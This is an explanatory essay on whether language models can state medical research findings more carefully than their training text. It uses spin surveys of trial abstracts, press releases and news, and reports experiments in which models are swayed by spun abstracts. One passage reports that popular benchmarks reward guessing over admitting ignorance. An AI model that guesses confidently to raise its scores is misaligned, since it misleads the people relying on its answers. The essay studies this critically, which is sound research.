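# Can a language model be trained to make more careful claims than the text it learned from?

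## What it means to be more careful than the training text

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing, its training corpus, and uses them to produce text. People wrote most of that corpus, and people often claim more than they can show. For example, a press release may present a correlation as a cause, or a trial report may emphasise the one result that came out well. People now use language models to summarise medical research and explain it to patients, so it matters whether a model repeats these habits or can make more careful claims than the text it learned from. Medicine is a good field for studying this question because readers can check a trial report's conclusion against the results printed a few lines above it.

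### How a model learns from a corpus

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting "base model" using example answers, ratings and rewards.

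*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter stages of the same kind took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The training data drew on a collection of academic PDFs that includes 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens, so scientific papers are a substantial part of what such a model learns from.

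A model learns style as well as facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model that can write new poems in the style of 19th-century romantic poetry after training on enough of it. Trial abstracts also have a style, including a customary way of wording the conclusion after a disappointing result.

A model would pick up that custom in pretraining because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, favours matching the frequencies in the corpus. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those frequencies. Suppose that 60 of every 100 abstracts of trials with a non-significant main result contain spin, which is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they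 are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites about that share from an earlier survey. If the model had to choose only between a spun and an unspun abstract, giving the spun one a probability of 0.6 would produce an average loss of 0.67. A more careful model that gave it 0.1 would have a loss of 1.42, and further pretraining would move its probability back towards 0.6.

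However, the frequencies that matter are those in similar contexts, and a corpus contains many kinds of writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a more worrying version of this hypothesis, in which the assistant is a patchwork of many speakers and gets its values from whatever those fragments contain. If either account is right, a model has learned to write like both a careful statistician and a careless publicist, and how careful its claims are depends largely on which of them post-training favours.

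Post-training can make a model's claims more careful or less careful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models may replicate factual errors in a large corpus, and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But most of the popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know", so developers who optimise for these tests reward models for guessing instead of admitting ignorance.

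A model can also be less careful than its training text, even when that text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in such a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because no pattern connects a person to a date.

### TruthfulQA and the imitation of falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early test of whether models repeat errors from their training text. Its 817 questions were written to catch "imitative falsehoods", the paper's term for false answers that are likely given the training text. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and each is one that some people would get wrong. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about mirrors reflecting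 light. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if models that imitate text better also imitate its mistakes better.

Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more. Because the questions were chosen this way, a score of 58% does not estimate how often models repeat misconceptions in ordinary use. The human score came from one person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions, so it does not measure the training text either. We would have to score the training text on the same task to show that a model does worse or better than it, and that score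 is best called the human-text baseline. The decline with size was found in the models of 2021, and Lin and colleagues already recorded better scores for newer models trained by other methods.

Most of these questions have an answer that is plainly false. Overclaiming is usually subtler, since an author can mislead readers even when every number is correct.

### The parts of epistemic care

Epistemic care means matching a claim's strength, scope and causal force to the evidence, without overstating or understating it. A claim can become more careful in one of these respects and less careful in another. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared findings in papers with the versions in news stories and tweets. In its opening example, a paper reported that fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight correlated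 with dieting and unhealthy weight control. The retelling changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a cause of eating disorders. But it also contained the word "could", so it sounded less certain than the original, and a measure of care based on counting hedges would have rated it as an improvement.

Confidence is how sure the wording sounds. Scope is the range of people and conditions to which a claim applies. Causal strength is whether the claim is that one thing causes another or only goes with it. Wührl and colleagues label all three, calling them certainty, generality and causality. They also label sensationalism, the use of urgent or exaggerated language to stir a reader. Sensationalism belongs to a wider part of carefulness, emphasis, which also includes the order of the results and what the author leaves out. The last part is a willingness to say "unknown"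 when the evidence does not settle a question.

These parts are easier to define than to score. Wührl and colleagues' annotators had degrees in the relevant field or a closely related one, but their agreement on causality, certainty and generality was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Epistemic care differs from accuracy. A model that makes up a birthday and happens to get it right is accurate but careless, and a well-supported claim can turn out to be false even if its author stated it carefully.

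Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims prove true, comes closer but is not enough. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", the user never learns about the 30% risk of error. Calibrated claims can also be uninformative. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right on average but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues' theoretical measure of calibration compares the model's output with its training distribution, so if that distribution contains spin, a model can match it closely by reproducing spin at the same rate.

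Hedging everything fails for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% for truthfulness. They therefore score informativeness separately. Their best model gave true and informative answers only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for a human. A careful model needs discrimination, the ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, and should state the supported ones plainly.

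### A breast cancer trial and two ways of reporting it

In *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*, Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned one of the two drugs to 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome, which the trial was designed to test, was the time until the disease progressed again. The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95.14% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14 and P = .43. The researchers concluded in the abstract that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole" and that the efficacy end points slightly favoured it.

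A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients' disease progresses in the two groups. The estimate of 0.92 means an 8% lower rate on fulvestrant. The interval gives, roughly, the values that the data do not rule out, and here it runs from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. Different conclusions need different parts of that range:

| Claim about fulvestrant | Hazard ratios it requires | Does 0.74 to 1.14 establish it? |
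|---|---|---|
| More effective | Below 1 | No, values up to 1.14 remain |
| At least as effective | 1 or below | No, values up to 1.14 remain |
| Not more effective | 1 or above | No, values down to 0.74 remain |
| Not worse by more than a set margin | Below the margin | Only if the margin is above 1.14 |
| No difference demonstrated | A range that includes 1 | Yes |

The abstract states as a finding that fulvestrant is "at least as effective" as anastrozole, but the evidence only makes this probable. Based on the P value, a reader with no prior leaning should give odds of between three and four to one that fulvestrant delays progression at least as well as anastrozole.

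Trialists can properly support this kind of claim with a noninferiority test. They set in advance the largest disadvantage they would accept, called the margin, and check that the confidence interval stays within it. Osborne and colleagues mention neither a margin nor a noninferiority test in their abstract.

The phrase about end points favouring fulvestrant rests on secondary outcomes, mainly the duration of response, which was significantly longer on fulvestrant. The proportion of patients who responded was 17.5% on both drugs. The conclusion is careful in other ways. It is limited to the kind of patient studied, and random assignment justifies its causal language. Every number may be right, but the conclusion is too confident, overemphasises the results that favour fulvestrant, and omits the fact that the trial left the main comparison open.

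Yun and colleagues reprint this abstract, with the drug names masked, beside a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The rewrite concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B". Taken literally, this rules out an advantage that the interval allows, possibly a large one, though a specialist may read it as "we did not show it to be more effective", which is fine. The rewrite also drops a non-significant result that favoured fulvestrant (42.2% of patients had some clinical benefit, against 36.1%) and adds the death rates, which were slightly higher on fulvestrant (35.4% against 33.5%). A better conclusion would be that the trial did not establish which drug delays progression longer, and that the data fit anything from a 26% lower to a 14% higher rate of progression on fulvestrant.

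More data narrowed the range but did not show which drug worked better. In *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women*, Vergote and Robertson (2004) report a hazard ratio of 0.98 in a sister trial of the same two drugs and 0.95 for the two trials together, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.10. They still write "at least as effective", and refer to "equal efficacy" in their closing summary.

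The same review covers another trial in which, among patients with hormone-sensitive tumours, fulvestrant had a hazard ratio of 1.10 against the older drug tamoxifen, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.36. If the two drugs in the Osborne trial are swapped, its result becomes 1.09, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.35, which is almost identical. By the earlier logic, tamoxifen was "at least as effective" as fulvestrant, with the estimate slightly in its favour. Vergote and Robertson instead write that fulvestrant "appears to have a similar efficacy to tamoxifen". The review worded nearly equivalent evidence differently, and both times the wording favoured the newer drug. This is a systematic error. Random errors differ from writer to writer and tend to cancel out, but a bias that writers share remains however many papers a model learns from.

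### Three meanings of "above the corpus"

The modest goal is a model that is more careful than the average text it learned from. After a result like this, it would write "at least as effective" less often than trial authors do, and we could measure the difference against the human-text baseline.

A harder goal is to be more careful than the most careful texts as a group. The neutral rewrite belongs in that group because its writers tried to remove spin, but it can still mislead in the opposite direction. A model that imitated such writers perfectly would copy that mistake. To be more careful than they are, it would have to apply their principles more consistently than they do.

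The most demanding goal is a model more careful than even the best text in the corpus on each question. It would have to catch overclaims that no author had flagged, either by reasoning from the reported data or by using an external check, which is a source of correction that does not depend on the original authors' judgement, such as a trial registry or a later replication.

None of these goals necessarily requires a model to invent a new standard. Scientific writing includes reporting guidelines, critical reviews and papers about spin. A corpus of academic PDFs could easily contain articles like Yun and colleagues' own, which shows spun and neutral abstracts side by side. But a model can learn to describe the standard without learning to follow it, and Yun and colleagues found that models that can often recognise spin when asked are still swayed by it. Next-word prediction gives some reason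 to expect that gap, because it rewards a model for criticising spin when the surrounding text is a critique and for producing spin when the surrounding text is an ordinary abstract.

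## How often medical abstracts and press releases overclaim

The fulvestrant abstract is one example, and a model would learn to word conclusions that way only if many other authors did the same. Medical researchers have counted how many do. Their surveys are the nearest thing we have to a baseline for medical conclusions written by humans, but the rates range from under 10% to 100%, so it matters how the researchers counted.

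### How a spin survey works

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) set a pattern that many later surveys follow. Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and kept the 72 that compared parallel groups of patients, clearly identified a primary outcome, and found no statistically significant difference on it (P ≥ .05). Researchers often call these null trials, although a null result does not show that the treatment has no effect. Two readers then used a standardised form to compare each article's wording with its result for the primary outcome.

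The survey relies on the primary outcome because most trials measure many outcomes. If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reach P < .05 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Naming one outcome in advance is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever one turns out to be significant. A common kind of spin is to base the conclusion on that significant outcome anyway.

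Boutron and colleagues counted wording as spin whatever the authors' motive, so a high rate does not mean that authors set out to deceive. They found these rates in the 72 articles:

| Part of the article | Articles with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
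| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

The 58% estimate for abstract conclusions is close to the figure used earlier to show how cross-entropy rewards imitation. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 70%.

Spin was twice as common in the abstract's conclusions as in the results section of the main text. For most of these trials, the results section described the findings without spin. This is encouraging for training a more careful model, because the information needed to correct an overclaim is often in the same document.

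### What spin looks like

*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin and sorted the practices into four groups: claims the study design cannot support, unjustified extrapolations or recommendations, selective reporting, and presentation that makes the data look stronger than they are.

*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 trials of machines that help patients practise movements, mostly after neurological illness or injury. The examples below come from these three works.

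| What the authors do | Example |
|---|---|
| Treat a null result as equivalence | They suggested that two myeloma regimens were comparable, although the trial had no noninferiority design |
| Emphasise a secondary outcome | They put a response rate of 51.7% at the front of the abstract and called the regimen "encouraging", although progression-free survival was only 4.4 months |
| Emphasise a subgroup | They called a difference with P = .1 in an exploratory subgroup a "trend to higher response" |
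| Explain the null result away | They attributed a null result (P = .477) to immature survival data and "baseline imbalances", and still presented the regimen as an important option |
| Compare patients only with their own starting point | They concluded that robotic therapy worked because patients improved, although the difference from the comparison group was not significant |
| Use causal language without randomisation | They wrote "X facilitates the rapid recovery of Y" after a study that did not assign the treatment at random |
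| Drop a caveat | They wrote in the article that a test for a fungal infection "appears to be a useful method" and needed more study, but in the abstract they called it "an objective test" |
| Leave out harms | In nine of ten reports on implantable heart defibrillators, they did not discuss complications |

Osborne and colleagues' fulvestrant abstract has both kinds of spin listed in the top two rows, and such combinations are common. Singstock and colleagues found more than one kind of spin in 11 of the 25 myeloma trials that had any.

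Readers need more information to notice some of these practices than others. They can see from the abstract alone that P = .1 is weak support for a "trend", but they need the full article to notice a dropped caveat. Even the full article may not show that researchers changed the primary outcome after planning the trial. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared published acupuncture trials with their plans in public registries. Of 64 trials that were registered in advance and published with a stated primary outcome, 25 had a published outcome that differed from the registered one, and in 15 of those the change favoured a significant result. A model that had only the article could not detect such a change.

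### Why the rates differ so much

In Chiu and colleagues' review, the lowest rate of spin was 9.7%, the share of lung cancer trials whose abstract conclusions did not match the results. The highest was 100%, in a set of ten defibrillator trials. Among trials that were designed to show that one treatment is better but did not show it, the median survey found spin in about 60% of abstracts.

Later surveys vary nearly as much. Won and colleagues found spin in 56% of 78 null acupuncture trials. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found it in 53% of 66 null trials. *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found it in 27% of 66 null cardiology trials.

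| Field | Trials included | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, December 2006 | 72 null trials | 58% |
| Acupuncture | 78 null trials | 56% |
| Allergy and immunology | 66 null trials | 53% |
| Cardiology | 66 null trials | 27% |
| Myeloma | 71 trials with any result | 35% |
| Robotic physiotherapy | 160 trials with any result | 97% |

Part of the spread comes from which trials each study included. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 14 of the 22 myeloma trials with a null primary outcome (64%) and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). The other three trials stopped too early for a full assessment. If Singstock and colleagues had included only null trials, as Boutron and colleagues did, they would have reported 64% instead of 35%. Myeloma research would then look slightly worse than medicine in general, rather than much better.

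The definition of spin matters at least as much. Singstock and colleagues also judged whether each trial's conclusion agreed with its primary result, and it did in 63 of the 71 trials. If they had checked only this, they would have found a problem in 11% of the trials, about a third of the rate they found by looking for any misleading practice.

The 97% for robotic physiotherapy comes partly from a strict checklist. Tier and colleagues used seven items and counted an abstract as spun if it failed any of them. One item required abstracts to mention adverse events, and 90% did not. That omission is a fault, but it is different from claiming that a treatment works when the trial did not show it. Another item covered such claims, and 77% of abstracts failed it, so the overall rate would have been at least 77% without the adverse events item.

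Even the 77% may be too high. In the 28% of trials with no named primary outcome, the raters treated every outcome as primary, and some trials had more than 20. A 250-word abstract can hardly report them all, and Tier and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too strict.

Raters also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

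κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Hamdan and colleagues' two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.67. In the robotics survey, kappa was 0.78 for whether an abstract mentioned adverse events, a nearly factual question, and 0.35 for whether the authors had interpreted a null result too enthusiastically.

On a third item, the omission of unfavourable results, the raters agreed 92.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.10. The item applied to just six trials, so they would have agreed about 91.7% of the time by chance, which mostly explains the low kappa. The kappa of 0.35 for enthusiasm about weak results is more troubling, because that enthusiasm is what we most want to measure.

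Some of the variation is probably real. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 10 of 12 abstracts from *Frontiers in Immunology*, but in 25 of 54 from two other journals. They used the same raters and the same form throughout, so a change of checklist can't explain the difference. Twelve abstracts are too few, though, to say much about *Frontiers in Immunology* itself.

A language model can check far more abstracts than a pair of raters can. GPT-4 Turbo, given a prompt that defined spin and listed its types, flagged 45% of 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatric journals, whatever their results. In a test on 30 spun abstracts and 30 that researchers had edited to remove spin, the model flagged all the spun ones and wrongly flagged about 9% of the edited ones. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the psychiatric abstracts, the true figure would be about 39%.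 But the edited abstracts were probably easier to recognize as free of spin than ordinary ones, so 39% may still be too high.

The surveys measure different things, so a single number would not summarize them well. For null trials, an overclaiming rate of around half is a reasonable summary, though the rate varies widely between fields. There is less evidence for successful trials, and the myeloma figure of 20% is one of the few direct estimates.

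Not all of this spin is severe. Eight of the surveys in Chiu and colleagues' review graded its severity, rating it "high" when, for example, the conclusion expressed no uncertainty, didn't mention the null primary outcome, or recommended the treatment. About 30% of the abstracts of null or inconclusive trials had a high level of spin.

### Stronger claims in the abstract than in the discussion

Many models will have seen the abstract of a paper but not the rest, because publishers often charge for the full text. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether this would mislead a model. Thelwall gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B full articles from eight journals and asked it to identify each article's main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.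 Each journal had between 193 and 2,955 articles with scores for all three sections.

In six of the eight journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to healthcare, the discussion had the weakest claims, and the strongest were in either the abstract or the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar scores.

Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, reasoning that the question was how a model would read the text. The ratings also measure only how strong a claim sounds, and a strong claim is not an overclaim if the evidence supports it. Discussions may sound weaker because authors put their caveats there. However, Boutron and colleagues had human readers compare the wording with the results, and those readers also found more spin in abstract conclusions than in discussions. A model trained mainly on abstracts would therefore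 learn medical findings in one of their least careful forms.

### From the abstract to the news

Training corpora also include press releases and news stories, which have many more readers than journals do. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, traced overclaims across journal articles, press releases and news stories. They collected 70 press releases about randomised trials from a four-month period, matched each to its scientific article, and found news coverage for 41.

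Spin appeared in the abstract conclusions of 28 of the 70 articles (40%) and in 33 of the 70 press releases (47%). Press releases had spin for 26 of the 28 articles whose abstracts had it, but for only 7 of the other 42. Among the trials with news coverage, 16 of the 17 abstracts with spin led to a press release and a news story with the same spin. This evidence suggests that most spin in the news began in the researchers' abstracts.

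Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated only if it went beyond the journal article. Their scale for causal claims ranked "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" below "might increase", followed by "can increase" and then "increases cancer risk".

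| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about humans from animal or laboratory work | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These findings are consistent with those of Yavchitz and colleagues. Press releases usually keep the spin in an abstract, and about a third or more make stronger claims than the article. A corpus that contains the article, the release and several news stories therefore has many copies of the same overclaim, some stronger than the original.

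The association between releases and news doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a journalist and a press officer might each exaggerate the same study independently. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing releases changes the news, using a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly assigned the releases to four groups. For one group they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For another they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of word. Press officers could refuse the suggestions.

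The effects in the randomised comparison were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording, and in 52% when they had not. For the main claims the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues compared releases by the wording that press officers published. Main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's claims did, and 39% of the time when they did not. But this comparison was not randomised, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

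The two sets of results are closer than they look. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a statement about cause and effect only from 17% to 40%, because some control releases already had one and press officers refused many of the suggestions. About 20% of news stories had such a statement when the release did, and almost none did otherwise. If the release really determines what journalists write, the trial should have increased these statements in the news by about 5 percentage points (20% of the 23-point increase in releases). It found 15% with the suggestions and 10% without, which is consistent with a real effect, although the trial was too small to rule out no effect.

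Careful wording also did not clearly reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested claims that better matched the evidence. Sumner and colleagues had earlier found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

Press officers were already becoming more careful. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation, but over 30% of the drafts in the trial had one before the researchers suggested any changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in causal overstatement after this research became widely known. The baseline for human text therefore changes over time, and a model trained on older releases may have learned habits that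 press officers have since begun to drop.

### What spin does to readers

Spin can influence even expert readers, so it matters whether a model repeats it. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested this on 300 clinicians in cancer research. Each read an abstract of a cancer trial with a null result, either the original, with spin, or a version that the researchers had rewritten without it. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) and were more interested in reading the full article.

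The clinicians rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem and still came away with a better opinion of the treatment. Tier and colleagues cite this experiment but mistakenly state that spin made the trials seem more rigorous. Their error makes spin look more harmful than the experiment found, so papers about spin need checking too.

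Patients reacted more strongly to spin. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 900 members of an online health community, most of them patients. Each person read one news story about a drug, with or without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

| Type of study in the news story | Rating with spin | Rating without spin | Difference |
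|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

These differences are probably larger than ordinary news would produce. The researchers looked for stories with spin in both the headline and the text, and when several stories covered the same study, they chose the one with the most spin. They also added cautions to the rewritten versions, so the experiments measure the combined effect of removing spin and adding cautions.

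Even the careful versions left readers optimistic. For animal and laboratory studies, the guidance for rewriting included a warning that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for use in patients, yet readers of the rewritten stories still rated the drugs 5.8 out of 10. Even a model's spin-free summary of such a study might therefore need an explicit warning about how unlikely success is.

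### Objections to the surveys

Most spin surveys use a P value threshold of .05 to decide which trials failed, so trials with P = .06 and P = .60 both count as null. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are arbitrary. An author who calls the treatment in the P = .06 trial promising may be reading the evidence better than a rater who dismisses both trials. A good test of epistemic care should therefore compare the claim with the whole confidence interval, as in the fulvestrant example, and should penalise an author who treats P = .06 as proof that a drug doesn't work.

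But the threshold can't explain most of the examples above. Investigators presented the myeloma regimen as an important option despite a P value of .477. Improvement from a patient's own starting point is weak evidence for a treatment at any threshold, because many patients improve anyway. A high P value does not establish equivalence, as the fulvestrant trial showed.

The 58% rate of spin applies to null trials, not to all medical papers. Null trials are a small and unusual part of the literature, and Boutron and colleagues kept only 72 of 616 reports. A model that summarised randomly chosen trials would therefore have fewer occasions to copy spin. But when a model summarises a null trial, the rate in null trials is the relevant one, because next-word prediction depends on what authors write in similar contexts.

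Surveys limited to null trials miss the overclaiming in reports of successful trials, which takes its own forms. Yavchitz and colleagues adapted the definition of spin to cover trials with any result, and found spin in 46% of press releases about trials with only null primary outcomes and 48% of those about other trials.

A harder objection is that authors are entitled to interpret their results. Earlier trials or a known biological mechanism may make a benefit more likely than it looks from one P value. A rater who marks the authors' optimism as spin may simply disagree with them, and the low agreement between raters suggests that this happens.

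But authors can make that argument openly. They can write that the trial did not show a benefit and that other evidence gives reason to expect one, so that readers can weigh each part. The surveys mostly flag conclusions that present the hopeful interpretation as though the trial had established it. The objection is still reasonable for borderline wording. A training method that relied on a single rater's labels would teach the model that rater's opinions along with the standard.

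### An error that authors share

Spin surveys can't show by themselves that medical writing leans towards optimism, because they count only wording that favours the treatment. They would miss a paper that wrongly dismissed a useful drug. To learn which way the errors lean, we need a study that looks for errors in both directions.

Yavchitz and colleagues asked pairs of assessors to read the full articles on 70 trials and judge whether patients should get the treatment. Other pairs, who did not know what the articles said, judged from the press releases alone. The two judgements differed for 22 of the 70 trials. The press release made the treatment look better than the article did in 19 of these, and worse in 3. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

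Some errors are ordinary slips. Hamdan and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the allergy trials from Australia had spin, but their table reports spin in three of seven Australian trials and neither of the two Austrian ones, so they seem to have confused the countries. Other researchers have no reason to make the same mistake, and a model that read widely would be unlikely to learn it. Errors in reports of null trials are more systematic, because journals, employers and reporters all tend to reward good news, which gives researchers a common reason to describe their treatments too favourably.

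Commercial interest seems to explain little of this. Some spin is deliberate, as in an email Chiu and colleagues describe about trials of the drug gabapentin, where the writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". But when they combined seven surveys covering 1,110 studies, those with industry funding were 1.08 times as likely to have spin as the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. Won and colleagues found no significant association between spin and trial registration.

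Spin also appears in leading journals. Hamdan and colleagues chose the ten most cited journals in their field, and the psychiatric abstracts came from three of the most prestigious journals in psychiatry. Editors and reviewers had approved all of these papers. A developer who kept only registered trials that had no industry funding and appeared in leading journals would still train a model on a great deal of spin.

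## How existing models handle overclaiming research

If models pick up the optimism of medical writing, they should show it when they read or summarise trial reports. Researchers have tested this mostly on models released between 2023 and 2025. These models tended to accept the reports' favourable wording, and many also made careful claims broader. It is harder to tell which stage of training causes this.

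### Recognising spin and resisting it

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models from 2023 and 2024 the 30 pairs of spun and neutral cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment on clinicians. Seven of the models were closed and general-purpose, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight were open and general-purpose, and seven were open and adapted to biomedicine.

In the first test, each model judged whether an abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, while the models near 50% gave the same answer for every abstract. The biomedical models did no better than other open models (63% against 64%).

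The models then answered the same questions as the clinicians, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for spun abstracts than for neutral ones.

| Question | Clinicians | Models, plain prompt | Models told which abstracts had spin | Models told to look for spin first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | 0.71 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| Rigour of the study | −0.59 | 0.28 | −1.43 | −0.64 |
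| Importance of the study | −0.38 | 1.26 | −0.45 | 0.67 |
| Interest in the full article | 0.77 | 2.21 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Interest in another trial | 0.64 | 2.96 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

Spin raised the models' benefit ratings almost five times as much as it raised the clinicians', and all 22 models were more susceptible than the clinicians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, but when it later rated plain-language summaries of the same abstracts, it still scored the treatments 2.47 points higher if the original had spin.

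A model can recognise spin and still be swayed by it. When Yun and colleagues told the models which abstracts had spin, the difference in benefit ratings fell to 1.94. When they instead told the models to look for spin and then rate the treatment, it fell to 1.14, even though the models' own judgements about spin were often wrong. If the models had only needed to know which abstracts had spin, the correct labels should have helped more. The models seem to have had some ability to judge the wording, but they didn't use it when asked only about the treatment.

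However, a smaller difference between the ratings doesn't always mean better judgement. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit of a cervical screening method at 7 from the spun abstract and 3 from the neutral one. When prompted to check for spin first, it gave 4 and 2. The difference halved, but both ratings fell, so the prompt may have lowered the model's ratings in general as well as helping it discount spin.

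The ideal difference may not be zero either. The spun screening abstract reported a favourable result in a subgroup (14.4% against 11.4%, one-sided P = .035), and the neutral one reported the result for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%, P = .143). Two readers who each see a different version therefore have some reason to rate the method differently. The neutral version also concludes that the method "was not more effective", which is too strong for the same reason as in the fulvestrant rewrite. A model that trusted every conclusion would therefore rate some treatments too high and others too low. The clinicians read the same texts, so comparing the models with them is more informative than the 3.38 alone, although models may use more of the rating scale than people do.

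Yun and colleagues also asked the models to write summaries that a ten-year-old could follow. When the summaries came from spun originals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the treatments 2.47 points higher and GPT-4o Mini rated them 3.59 points higher. The difference depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which wrote the summary. The experiment shows that enough spin survived to affect another model, but not how it would affect a patient, because no people rated the summaries. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries made the spin worse.

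No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on models from 2026. The original figures may overstate the problem in current models, particularly those that reason at length before answering, because the older models did much better when they looked for spin first.

### Reading a trial's main result

Newer models are very good at a related task, working out whether a trial met its primary outcome. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used this task to find spin without asking the models about it. They tested three OpenAI models from 2024 on the abstracts of 250 cancer trials, each with two groups of patients and one primary outcome. The models first saw only the conclusions, then the whole abstract. If a model mistakes a failed trial for a success from the conclusions alone, but corrects itself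 after reading the whole abstract, the conclusions may be misleading.

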